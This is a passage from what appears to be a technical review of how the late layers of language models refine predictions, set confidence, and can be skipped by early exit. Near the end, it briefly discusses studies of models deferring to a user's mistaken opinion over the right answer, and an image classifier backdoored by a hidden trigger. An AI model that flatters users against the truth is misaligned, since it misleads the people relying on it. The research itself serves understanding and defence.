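The trained model's runners-up also seem to be meaningful. When GPT-2 XL's top token was wrong, its second choice was correct 32% of the time if that second choice had settled at least seven layers before the output, compared with 17% if it was still changing at the last layer. Useful work in the late layers would produce that gap, but so would easy contexts, where a good second choice is clear early and needs no further work.

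The order in which the token ranks settle is, on its own, weak evidence that the remaining layers carry out a learned ranking procedure. It shows that the lower ranks keep changing after the first is fixed, but calibration has to be measured to tell whether those changes improve the distribution. The observed order also depends on the logit lens. Lioubashevski and colleagues deliberately avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which could hide changes among the runners-up.

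### Fewer layers left in newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and tests on newer models cover only parts of the finding. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal saw a result consistent with it in Qwen3-4B. After the layer where multiple-choice rankings stabilise, the winning option kept its rank more consistently than the other three. The researchers did not test whether those three settled in order.

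Their figures for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the late layers can do more than refine a settled answer. On three of four question sets, the accuracy of answers read from the model rose by another 14 to 17 percentage points between that layer and the output. On the fourth, a set of graduate-level questions, accuracy fell from 41% to 32%. With 100 questions per set, the fall could be partly chance, but either way the late layers were still changing which option ranked first.

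*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured where the top token settles in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and exceeded half in five of the six models. The median token in gpt-oss-20B settled at 87% of depth, which leaves only about three of its 24 layers in which the tokens ranked second, third and fourth could settle one after another. At least half of its tokens settled too late to meet the 85% cut-off that Lioubashevski and colleagues used.

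Hu obtained these figures with the logit lens, which can make an answer appear to settle later than it does. Also, Llama-3.1-8B, the only model in the group with no training after pretraining, tended to get stuck in loops, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 distinct ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may partly explain why this model's tokens settled so early.

Hu also found that the probabilities start to concentrate on a few tokens around the middle of the network, well before the top token is fixed. Hu combines this with the earlier work into a sequence in which the distribution narrows, then the top token is fixed, then the next-ranked tokens are. Hu measured only the first two steps on the new models.

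### Hard problems and hard words

If models used their late layers to build on earlier results, harder problems should need more of them. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later tokens:

depth score = sum of (l × effect of layer l) / sum of effects

If layers 10 and 30 had equal effects and no other layer had any, the score would be 20. The team computed the score for competition maths problems of increasing difficulty and for questions that chain several facts together, with 20 examples at each level. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

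They also examined individual problems in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing one token's state at one layer with an average state. If the model worked through (3 + 4) × 5 in order, erasing the 5 should matter until a later layer than erasing the 3 or the 4. In the arithmetic they tested, all the numbers mattered equally until about the middle layer, and erasing any of them after that had little effect. The results were less clear for questions that chained two facts, but the second half of the layers still showed no sign of step-by-step work.

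The 14B version of Qwen 2.5 appears to spread similar work over more, smaller steps than the much shallower 1.5B version. Researchers fitted linear maps from the small model's states to the large model's, and each layer of the small model best matched the layer at the same relative depth in the large one.

The architecture doesn't force models to work this way. When Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger when the models weren't also trained to predict the text of the questions. The researchers suspect that predicting such uncertain text uses up capacity. They illustrate this with only a few examples, so the evidence is preliminary.

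Gupta and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that depth does depend on difficulty. They call the forward pass "guess-then-refine" because later layers replace most of the common words that rank first in early layers. Nouns and verbs reach first place much later than words like "the". Multiple-choice questions show a similar pattern, since narrowing the answer to a letter is easier than choosing the right letter. In Pythia-6.9B, the letters A to D moved into the top ranks during the first half of the network, and which of them ranked first kept changing during the second half.

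The two studies measure different things. Gupta and colleagues ask when a particular word becomes the top prediction, and they say they study the layers before saturation. Csordás and colleagues ask which layers produce results that later tokens use, averaged over a whole problem. A harder problem might require more steps in the text without requiring more layers for any single token, and a noun can settle later than "the" whether the problem is easy or hard.

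In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) connect late changes in the prediction to correct answers. They studied reasoning models from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families on hard maths and science questions. For each token, they found the first layer at which the logit lens's probabilities came close to the final ones, and counted the tokens that reached this point only in the last 15% of layers. Words like "and" and "is" usually reached it early, while numbers after an equals sign and final answers often reached it only in the deeper layers. In one example, though, the answer "13" emerged at an earlier layer each time the model repeated it.

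Responses with a larger share of late tokens were more often correct. The correlation averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model setting and question set. The correlation between response length and correctness averaged −0.594. These correlations look stronger than they would for single responses because the team sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages. The link between late tokens and correctness could also reflect style, since a response with more equations and fewer connecting words would have more late tokens even if no individual token needed more processing. Still, the link is hard to reconcile with the idea that the last layers only make small adjustments to a finished prediction. For many of the tokens that carry a calculation, the prediction is still forming in those layers, and few layers remain after it settles.

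## Do the remaining layers set the model's confidence?

A layer can raise the top answer's probability from 55% to 95% without changing which answer is on top. In the toy vocabulary of Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, scores of 1.3, 0.7 and 0 give probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%. Multiplying every score by five changes the probabilities to 95%, 5% and 0.1%.

The text changes only if the software samples. Sampling produces a wrong city 45% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. The difference compounds over a longer reply. If the top token has a 95% probability at each of ten such choices, sampling picks it all ten times in 60% of tries, but at 55% it does so only about once in 400 tries.

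The model's probability also matters to anyone who uses it to decide which answers need checking, for instance by accepting those above 90% and sending the rest to a person. This works only if answers given 95% probability are right about 95% of the time. If they are right only 55% of the time, the model was more useful before the later layers raised its confidence.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right, and likewise for every other figure. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps:

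expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Take 100 invented answers that fall into two bins:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 22 (55%) | 0 |
| 90–100% | 60 | 95% | 45 (75%) | 0.20 |

The error is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. (The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.20.) If the later layers also raise the confidence of the first 40 answers to 95% without changing the answers, the model still gets 67 out of 100 right, but the error rises to 0.28.

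A low error isn't enough either. A model that gave all 100 answers a confidence of 67% would have an error of zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't show which answers to doubt.

### Neurons that flatten the whole distribution

Some neurons in the last layer seem to adjust confidence and do little else. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do this. Such a neuron adds a long vector to the state in directions that the unembedding matrix multiplies by almost zero, so the vector barely changes any token's score directly. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the state's 768 directions are like this. The vector acts through the rescaling just before the unembedding, which divides the whole state by a measure of its size. Making the state longer increases the divisor, which shrinks everything else in the state.

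Suppose the part of the state that affects the scores has length 3, and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 that the output step ignores. The total length goes from 3 to 5, so every score falls to 60% of its old value. Canberra's probability drops from 95% to 84%, but it stays in first place. A vector that the output step ignores can therefore still change the next token's probabilities if it is long enough.

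Stolfo and colleagues call these entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads probability across tokens, and it is zero when one token has all the probability. The distribution gets flatter as an entropy neuron becomes more active, and turning the neuron down sharpens it.

To test the explanation, the researchers disabled neurons by replacing a neuron's activity with its average over a body of text. They then measured the change in the loss, the training penalty that grows as the model gives the actual next token less probability. They did this once with the rescaling responding to the change as usual and once with the divisor held at its original value. A neuron that works by promoting particular tokens should have about the same effect in both versions, and over 25,600 tokens of web text this was true of 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy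 neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some of them most of it. In LLaMA2 7B, disabling neurons of this kind changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top token.

One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly increases the model's loss where the prediction is right and prevents very large losses where the model is confidently wrong. The neuron is also active on repeated text, which makes models very confident. Researchers gave the model 100 tokens followed by the same 100, and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first pass. This lowered the entropy of the output by up to 70%.

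Other neurons change confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the general frequency of words, which is a sensible guide when the context gives few clues. Stolfo and colleagues disabled these neurons in Pythia 410M while holding constant the part of the scores that tracks word frequency, and much of their effect disappeared. One of these neurons brings the output closer to real word frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which the model tends to over-predict.

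It is less clear how much models need entropy neurons. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in GPT-2 models with a fixed number, one rescaling step at a time, retraining the models briefly along the way. The entropy neurons became inactive, as the explanation predicts, but the loss on a filtered text collection rose by only 0.03 to 0.10. On the unfiltered version, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, apparently because the model was extremely overconfident on a tiny number of sequences. The rescaling may therefore matter most on unusual inputs, though the retraining could also have let other parts of the network partly compensate for its loss.

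### Confidence layer by layer

Entropy neurons show that the last layer can lower confidence, but not that the late layers as a whole bring it closer to the model's accuracy. *Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) tested this by applying the logit lens to four models on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Each model has 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31.

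| Model | Accuracy starts to rise | Accuracy levels off | Calibration error peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 22 | 25–26 | about 28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 17 | about 28 |
| Mistral-7B | 16–17 | 24 | about 28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 27 | 27–28 |

In all four models, the calibration error then fell through the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. The researchers call this a confidence correction phase, in which the model first becomes overconfident and then less so. If the pattern is general, stopping early at a middle layer can give correct answers with poorly calibrated probabilities.

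Flat accuracy doesn't prove that every answer is settled, because changes from right to wrong can cancel out changes from wrong to right. The logit lens may also distort confidence at layer 28. The phase is also hard to see on other tasks. On datasets that test grammar, cause and effect, and the tone of film reviews, Phi-2's accuracy kept climbing through the late layers, so better calibration there could be a by-product of better answers.

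The cause of the correction is uncertain. In Phi-2, Joshi and colleagues averaged the directions in which the last three layers moved the state. Adding a small amount of this average to the state lowered the calibration error without hurting accuracy, even on question sets they had not used to find it. The same method failed in the other three models. Joshi and colleagues also deleted from the unembedding matrix the directions that barely affect its output, and calibration changed little. This result is not evidence against entropy neurons, because the deletion leaves their effect in place. Those neurons act on the divisor, which the rescaling computes before the unembedding.

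Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to track the probability of a model's final answer across layers, testing five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. One might expect a difference if the late layers adjusted confidence to suit each question. The probability levelled off somewhat lower for wrong answers, so its final value does carry some information about correctness.

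Wrong answers also tended to settle slightly later. Across 85 combinations of model and test (some datasets came in more than one version), the correlation between being wrong and settling late was positive in 81, but it exceeded 0.3 in only 27 and never reached 0.5. These counts come from the paper's table, and its text gives somewhat different shares. In two of the models, the delay for wrong answers was larger on datasets where the model did better, which Kim and colleagues take as an early sign that more capable models may treat uncertain questions differently.

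### What post-training changes

Pretraining and post-training reward confidence differently, and most of the mechanism research concerns models that have only been pretrained. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, often using reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

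Suppose a model answers questions with two possible answers, and its first choice is right 55% of the time, but it can't tell when. The average pretraining loss is 1.38 if the model gives that choice a probability of 95%, and 0.69 if it gives 55%, so training pushes the probability towards the true rate. Now suppose training instead rewards each sampled answer that is right. At 55% confidence, 50.5% of the samples are right, and at 95% confidence, 54.5% are. The average reward keeps rising until confidence reaches 100%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a theory along similar lines. The theory predicts good calibration after pretraining under certain conditions. It gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, but doesn't rule it out.

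*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. In Llama 3.1 8B they went from 38 to 596, and the expected calibration error rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points across the models, which accounts for part of that rise. But the most confident answers also became less reliable. Of the answers Qwen3-8B gave with at least 95% confidence, 97% were right before post-training and 74% after. Chat formatting explains some of the increase in confident errors, but these errors were still 4 to 14 times as common in three models tested with the same plain prompts before and after post-training.

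Under the logit lens, the extra confidence appears in the last layers. In Mistral-7B, a confidently wrong answer's lead over its nearest rival stayed near zero until about 85% of depth, then grew past 4 points, or odds of more than 50 to 1. The lead of confident right answers grew in almost the same way. By this reading, the late layers widened the lead of whichever answer was ahead, right or wrong. The top token also settled only in those layers, so they determined the answer and raised its probability at nearly the same time.

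Entropy neurons don't obviously explain the change. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. That comparison didn't measure how active the neurons are, so they might still lower the model's confidence less than they did before post-training.

Reinforcement learning in particular narrows the output distribution. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) found that the entropy of the first token of each response fell steadily during training, mostly because the model became more confident on examples that earned high rewards. In reasoning models, the final distribution can put nearly all the probability on a single token. *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top token in Qwen3-4B-Thinking typically gets over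 90% of the probability and the top two together get over 99%, while the distributions at the middle layers are much less concentrated.

This is a drawback when a model gets several attempts at a problem. Users can normally make the attempts more varied by raising the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax. Higher temperatures helped older reasoning models solve more problems in up to 16 attempts, but did nothing for several newer ones or made their results worse. Tan and colleagues instead mixed in readings from the last several layers, restricted to the tokens that the final layer already ranks highly. Across their tests, this improved accuracy by an average of about 0.6 percentage points on a single attempt and 1.0 over 16 attempts.

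Those small gains suggest that the earlier layers hold some useful alternatives. The entropy figures alone aren't enough to show this, because an unfinished prediction is uncertain in any model. The team also skipped the final rescaling for earlier layers by default, which changes how spread out their probabilities look. In one older reasoning model, QwQ-32B, entropy rose in the last layer instead of falling.

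### Confidence after the answer

A model can also assess an answer after writing it, in the forward passes for later tokens. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had Gemma 4 31B answer 2,000 four-option factual questions. In a separate step, the model saw its answer again and chose to commit to it or to say "I don't know". Kumaran trained probes on the model's state immediately after the answer, before it had seen any mention of the choice.

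A probe's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen case of one kind a higher reading than a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The probe for the later decision scored 0.94 at layer 38, while the probe for whether the answer was right levelled off at about 0.66. The two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the state. At the end of the question, before the model answered, they scored at most 0.68 and 0.53 respectively, so most of the signal about the decision to commit appeared only after the answer. Probes on Gemma 3 27B showed a similar gap.

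Some gap is unavoidable, because a model's state helps determine its decision but not whether the answer is true. Kumaran's behavioural tests are more informative. Across eight models, the confidence a model stated in words predicted its decision to commit better than it predicted correctness. In the four models that answered without written reasoning, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that matched the answer's token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but did not predict correctness. The token probability itself predicted both about equally well, and in these four models it predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

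*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models are also overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Lowering confidence by the same amount on every task would therefore reduce the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence on the easiest tasks.

The evidence that late layers improve calibration comes mainly from four fairly small models and one set of exam questions. For post-trained models, the kind most people use, there is stronger evidence that late layers raise confidence without improving calibration, but it too depends on the logit lens. Repeating the layer-by-layer measurement of calibration error on one model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether post-training removes the late layers' correction or outweighs it.

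## What is lost or gained by stopping early?

The most direct way to test whether the remaining layers matter is to skip them. In early exit, the software stops the forward pass at a middle layer, applies the output step to the state there, and goes on to the next token. If the text stays the same, the choice of words didn't depend on the skipped layers. If the text gets worse, those layers were improving it, and if it gets better, they were harming it. Comparing the text won't reveal a change in calibration, though, such as the late improvement that Joshi and colleagues found. Early exit reduces the computation for each token, whereas cutting short a written chain of thought reduces the number of tokens.

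### Deciding when to stop

The software can't know in advance whether a prediction is settled, so it has to guess. Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, compute a confidence score c between 0 and 1 after each layer and stop at the first layer ℓ where

c_ℓ ≥ λ

A lower threshold λ saves more layers but lets more wrong words through.

One score they tried is the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the four-layer toy model, that gap was 0.37 after layer 1, when Sydney led, then 0.22 after layer 2 and 0.84 after layer 3. A threshold of 0.8 stops at layer 3 with Canberra and saves one layer. A threshold of 0.3 stops at layer 1 with Sydney. Another score measures how little the state's direction changed from one layer to the next, on the assumption that a steady state means a steady prediction. The team also trained a small classifier to judge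 from the state whether the top token already matched the final one. (The order in which lower-ranked tokens settle could supply yet another signal.)

The probability gap let the model stop earliest, but computing it takes many operations because the software has to score the whole vocabulary after every layer. In one setting for summarising news articles, the average number of layers per token fell from 8 to 2.62, but the number of arithmetic operations roughly doubled. The model still ran 2.57 times as fast because the software can score one layer's state while the next layer is running.

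A wrong token does more damage near the start of a text because every later token depends on it. Schuster and colleagues therefore made the threshold for stopping early stricter for the first tokens and relaxed it as the text went on.

### Skipped layers leave gaps in the cache

If the forward pass that produces "Canberra" stops at layer 50 of 80, layers 51 to 80 have no keys or values for that position. If the next token needs all 80 layers, its attention from layer 51 onward can't use information from that position.

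Schuster and colleagues fill the gap by copying the exit layer's state to every skipped layer and computing keys and values from it with each layer's own matrices. This takes much less computation than running the layers in full. They tested it on a version of Google's T5 with 8 layers in the part that writes the text, using an oracle, a test procedure with access to the full model's answer. The oracle stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the final one, so only the copied states could change the summary. The summaries scored 38.24 on a measure of overlap with human-written ones, compared with 38.32 for the full model. When the team instead copied the exit layer's keys and values, the score fell to 23.02, so each layer apparently needs keys and values made by its own matrices.

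The oracle used an average of only 1.53 of the 8 layers per token. That figure is weak evidence about ordinary language models, because Schuster and colleagues had trained this model to predict the next word from every layer. T5 also has a separate network that reads the whole article first, and the oracle always ran that network in full.

### Early exit and layer removal in older models

The potential saving looked smaller in a model without such training. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) examined the first Llama 7B model's predictions at each layer on one programming problem. Tokens needed an average of 23.45 of the 32 layers, so even a perfect stopping rule that added no computation would have saved at most 26%. The word "range" became the top prediction at layer 7, lost that position between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it. The word "for" at the start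 of a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32 layers.

The team then trained models to finish earlier by randomly skipping layers, later ones more often, and penalising wrong predictions read from the middle layers. To avoid losing accuracy, they had the early layers draft several tokens and the remaining layers check the whole draft at once, which also fills the gaps in the cache. This made models 1.34 to 2.16 times as fast, depending on the task. The late layers still do most of their work, and the time saved comes from processing several tokens in parallel, so the speedup doesn't show that the late layers are unnecessary.

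Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers permanently, for every token. They looked for a block of layers whose input and output states pointed in nearly the same direction, cut it out, and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. The block was usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer. Llama 2 70B kept nearly all of its accuracy on the MMLU exam questions until 40% to 50% of its layers were removed, and then fell to chance. The limit was about 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models.

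Removing layers did more harm on other tests. The loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as the researchers removed more layers. Removing any layers lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a situation. Small errors adding up over a long written solution don't fully explain the difference, because removing many layers still did little harm on MMLU when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

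Half of an 80-layer network includes many layers that run before an answer settles, so the experiment tests more than the loss of the layers that run afterward. The retraining may also have let other layers take over some of the lost work. Still, the experiment shows that a multiple-choice score can fail to reflect a good deal of damage.

### The oracle test on newer models

Newer models seem to have far fewer layers that can be skipped. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, tested six models on 100 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K. For every token, they ran all the layers, read the logits after each one with the logit lens, and compared them with the final logits by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They took the next token from the first layer whose similarity reached a threshold. For each model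 and question set, they chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than five percentage points. They reran the whole model on the full text at every step, so gaps in the cache could not affect the result.

| Model | MMLU accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped | GSM8K accuracy, full → early exit | Layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% → 38% | 4.69% | 21% → 17% | 2.13% |
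| Llama 3 8B | 54% → 52% | 0.18% | 37% → 33% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% → 73% | 0.32% | 85% → 82% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24% → 24% | 0.00% | 53% → 53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B | 41% → 39% | 0.10% | 54% → 51% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% → 69% | 7.26% | 61% → 57% | 4.48% |

On MMLU, Llama 2 7B could skip an average of one and a half of its 32 layers per token, while Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, could skip only about one layer every 17 tokens. Each set has 100 questions, so a five-point loss is only five answers, and the exact thresholds partly reflect chance. Qwen2's MMLU result is hard to interpret because the model scores no better than guessing even with every layer running.

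The test requires similar logits across the whole vocabulary, and most of those belong to tokens the model would never write, so when newer models pass it only near the last layer, that doesn't show that their answers settle that late. In the toy model, the similarity to the final logits is 0.90 after layer 1, 0.998 after layer 2 and 0.98 after layer 3. With a threshold of 0.999, the model runs all four layers, although Canberra has been the top token since layer 2. With a threshold of 0.85, it stops after layer 1 and answers Sydney. Raising the threshold to prevent wrong words therefore also makes the model run extra layers for words that are already settled.

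An oracle that stopped as soon as the top token had settled would never change a word, and so would lose no accuracy, provided the software always picks the top token, as it did here. It could also skip far more layers. Hu's measurements give a rough idea of how many. In Llama 3.1 8B, two thirds of the tokens settled before the last quarter of the layers, so stopping those tokens there would save at least 17% of the layers. Hu's text was repetitive, so the saving on exam questions would probably be smaller, but 17% is far above the 0.18% in the table. In GPT-OSS 20B, half the tokens had settled by 87% of depth, so the saving would be at least 6%, close to what Wei and colleagues found.

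The small percentages show that the late layers of these models keep changing the scores as a whole, which fits the view that those layers refine the distribution. They are not an upper limit on early exit, and they are consistent with the evidence that top tokens often settle before the end. The logit lens may also exaggerate the changes.

The decline across generations is less general than the paper's title suggests. Wei and colleagues scored 19 models on "early-exit adaptability", which combines the share of layers skipped with the similarity to the final logits and averages the result over all possible exit layers. The Llama models fell from 0.52 in the second generation to between 0.44 and 0.47 in later ones. The Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rose from 0.36 to 0.41 and then 0.51, and GPT-OSS 20B had the highest score, at 0.59. The score also predicts the oracle's results poorly.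 Qwen3 8B and Llama 2 7B score almost the same, yet on MMLU the oracle skipped 47 times as many layers in Llama 2 as in Qwen3.

Training seems to affect how much of its depth a model uses. In Pythia 12B, the middle layers' predictions became less like the final ones as pretraining went on. In Qwen3 4B, the instruction-tuned version reached its final logits later than the base version did. Training can also have the opposite effect. A version of Llama 3 8B trained with LayerSkip scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary version.

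### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

Stopping early can also improve the answer. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) introduced the term "overthinking" for networks that reach a correct prediction before the last layer. The remaining computation is wasted if the prediction stays correct, and harmful if the prediction becomes wrong.

One study of image classifiers, not language models, attached small classifiers at six points inside each network and trained them to name the object in the picture. Its main example used a network called VGG-16 and left the original network unchanged. VGG-16 had to choose among 200 kinds of object, and its final answer was right 59% of the time. At least one of the seven predictions, counting the final answer, was right 75% of the time. So in 16% of cases, an earlier prediction was right and the final answer was wrong. These cases make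 up about two fifths of the network's errors, and in other networks the share reached half.

The 75% overstates the achievable gain because it counts an input as correct if any of the network's seven predictions is right. A practical rule has to choose one prediction without knowing the answer. Stopping at the first sufficiently confident prediction raised VGG-16's accuracy only to 60.4%. Correct predictions that later layers overturned had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions, so the rule usually did not stop at them.

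Early exit helped far more when someone had trained the late layers to interfere. Kaya and colleagues tested a network with a hidden trigger, a small white square that made it label almost every picture a dog. On pictures with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time and the final output only 12%. Stopping at the first prediction with at least 80% confidence brought accuracy back to 84%.

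### When the prompt contains wrong answers

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, found a similar reversal in language models. They gave 11 models prompts containing up to 40 solved examples, followed by a new case to classify. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, for instance with "positive" and "negative" swapped on film reviews. The prompts came from 14 datasets on topics such as the tone of a text, hate speech and whether one sentence follows from another.

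Using the logit lens, the team found that early layers gave about the same accuracy with true and false examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what the team calls a critical layer. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, this happened between layers 13 and 14 for all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy kept improving with true examples but fell with false ones.

They also switched off the late layers entirely, keeping 16 layers of GPT-J, 30 of GPT-2 XL and 32 of GPT-NeoX. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

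| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers off | True examples, full model | True examples, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

GPT-J's late layers lowered its score by 10 points when the examples were false and raised it by only 1.5 when they were true. The effect is much weaker in GPT-2 XL, and in GPT-NeoX it is within the margin of error.

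Attention causes most of the accuracy loss from false examples in GPT-J. Switching off only the late attention heads raised accuracy with false examples to 47.6%, while doing the same to the late feed-forward networks left it at 38.0%. Some of these heads attend to earlier examples of the same class and copy their labels. Halawi and colleagues identified five such heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals. Removing those five, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets. Removing five random heads barely helped.

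Whether this counts as an error is debatable. If 40 examples in a row label good reviews "negative", a reader might reasonably conclude that the task is to swap the labels, and a model that follows the pattern is doing the task correctly. But late layers also lowered accuracy when the labels were random, which left no pattern to follow. When "positive" and "negative" were replaced with "A" and "B", early layers did no better than chance, so they must have been using the meanings of the words in the original test.

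The logit lens gives poor readings for some models, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models. On a task about how the meanings of two sentences relate, accuracy with false examples peaked at about 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. All these models are small or old by current standards. The largest has 20 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model.

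### Right answers that the model does not give

A user's mistaken opinion may affect a model much as false examples do. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tests whether late layers cause the model to defer to the user. It tracks the probability of each answer through the layers, with and without the opinion in the prompt, and finds the layer where the two runs differ most. It then swaps the states at that layer between the runs. If the state from the run with the opinion makes the model agree with the user in the run without it, the deference is already present in that state. But the swap can't show that late layers created the deference, because the state also includes everything that earlier layers added.

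*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) makes a similar comparison in Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. At each layer, it subtracts the score of the answer the user favours from the score of the unbiased answer. A difference that starts positive and ends negative would mean later layers had overturned the better answer. The paper uses a tuned lens, which may place a reversal too early.

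When a model counts letters, its late layers do seem to work against the right answer. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that probes can read the correct count from the model's state, but later layers shift probability away from it. Over about 100 examples, the feed-forward network in the last layer was mainly responsible and removed about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. The results varied a lot between examples, and a loss of that size changes the answer only if another answer is nearly as likely.

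*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examined cases in which a model invented a fact although the true answer was decodable from its middle layers. Three different ways of reading the state gave the same result, so the finding doesn't depend on one probe. In most of the models, increasing the state's support for the true answer corrected the first token in most failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. For example, a model that correctly begins with "New" can still write "New Delhi" instead of "New York City".

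When a model answers wrongly, finding the right answer in its internal state doesn't show that late layers suppressed it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer's state, using only trials where the model had chosen a wrong answer. On one task with about 50 possible answers, the probe found the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. The late layers had not erased the right answer, so stopping earlier would not obviously have helped.

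Sometimes the information even reaches the logits. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) looked at yes-or-no judgements of validity. The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid cases from invalid ones with a score of 0.887, where guessing gives 0.5. Suppose "yes" leads by 3 points in a valid case and by 1 point in an invalid one. The model answers "yes" both times, but the size of the lead still distinguishes the cases. The error then comes from a general lean towards "yes", which someone can correct using the logits alone.

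Studies of models that take sound or images as input also weaken the case that late layers in particular cause errors. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) found that false answers typically formed at about the same depth as correct ones and that later layers never revised them. *Revealing Perception and Generation Dynamics in LVLMs* (2025) describes an image model whose top word was "black" through the middle layers, until the wrong word "red" replaced it in the last two. But the top word also often changed in those two layers when the final answer was right, so a late change alone doesn't indicate an error.

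How many right answers stopping early could recover also depends on the questions. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained two probes at every layer of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, one to find the correct option and one to predict the model's choice. If the first probe is right more often than the model, the model's state contains knowledge that doesn't show up in its answers. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the difference in accuracy appears to be close to zero. On such questions, late layers can't be overturning many right answers, because the state holds few that the model doesn't already give.

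### Weakening the layers that reverse a prediction

If late layers sometimes replace true answers with false ones, weakening those layers should make a model more accurate. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Decoder Layer Skipping*, tried this on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. After each layer in the second half of the network, except the last, they compare the latest change in the predicted probabilities with the change that the previous layer made. If the new change mostly undoes the previous one, they treat the layer as likely to cause false statements and blend its output with its input:

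new state = α × (state after the layer) + (1 − α) × (state before the layer)

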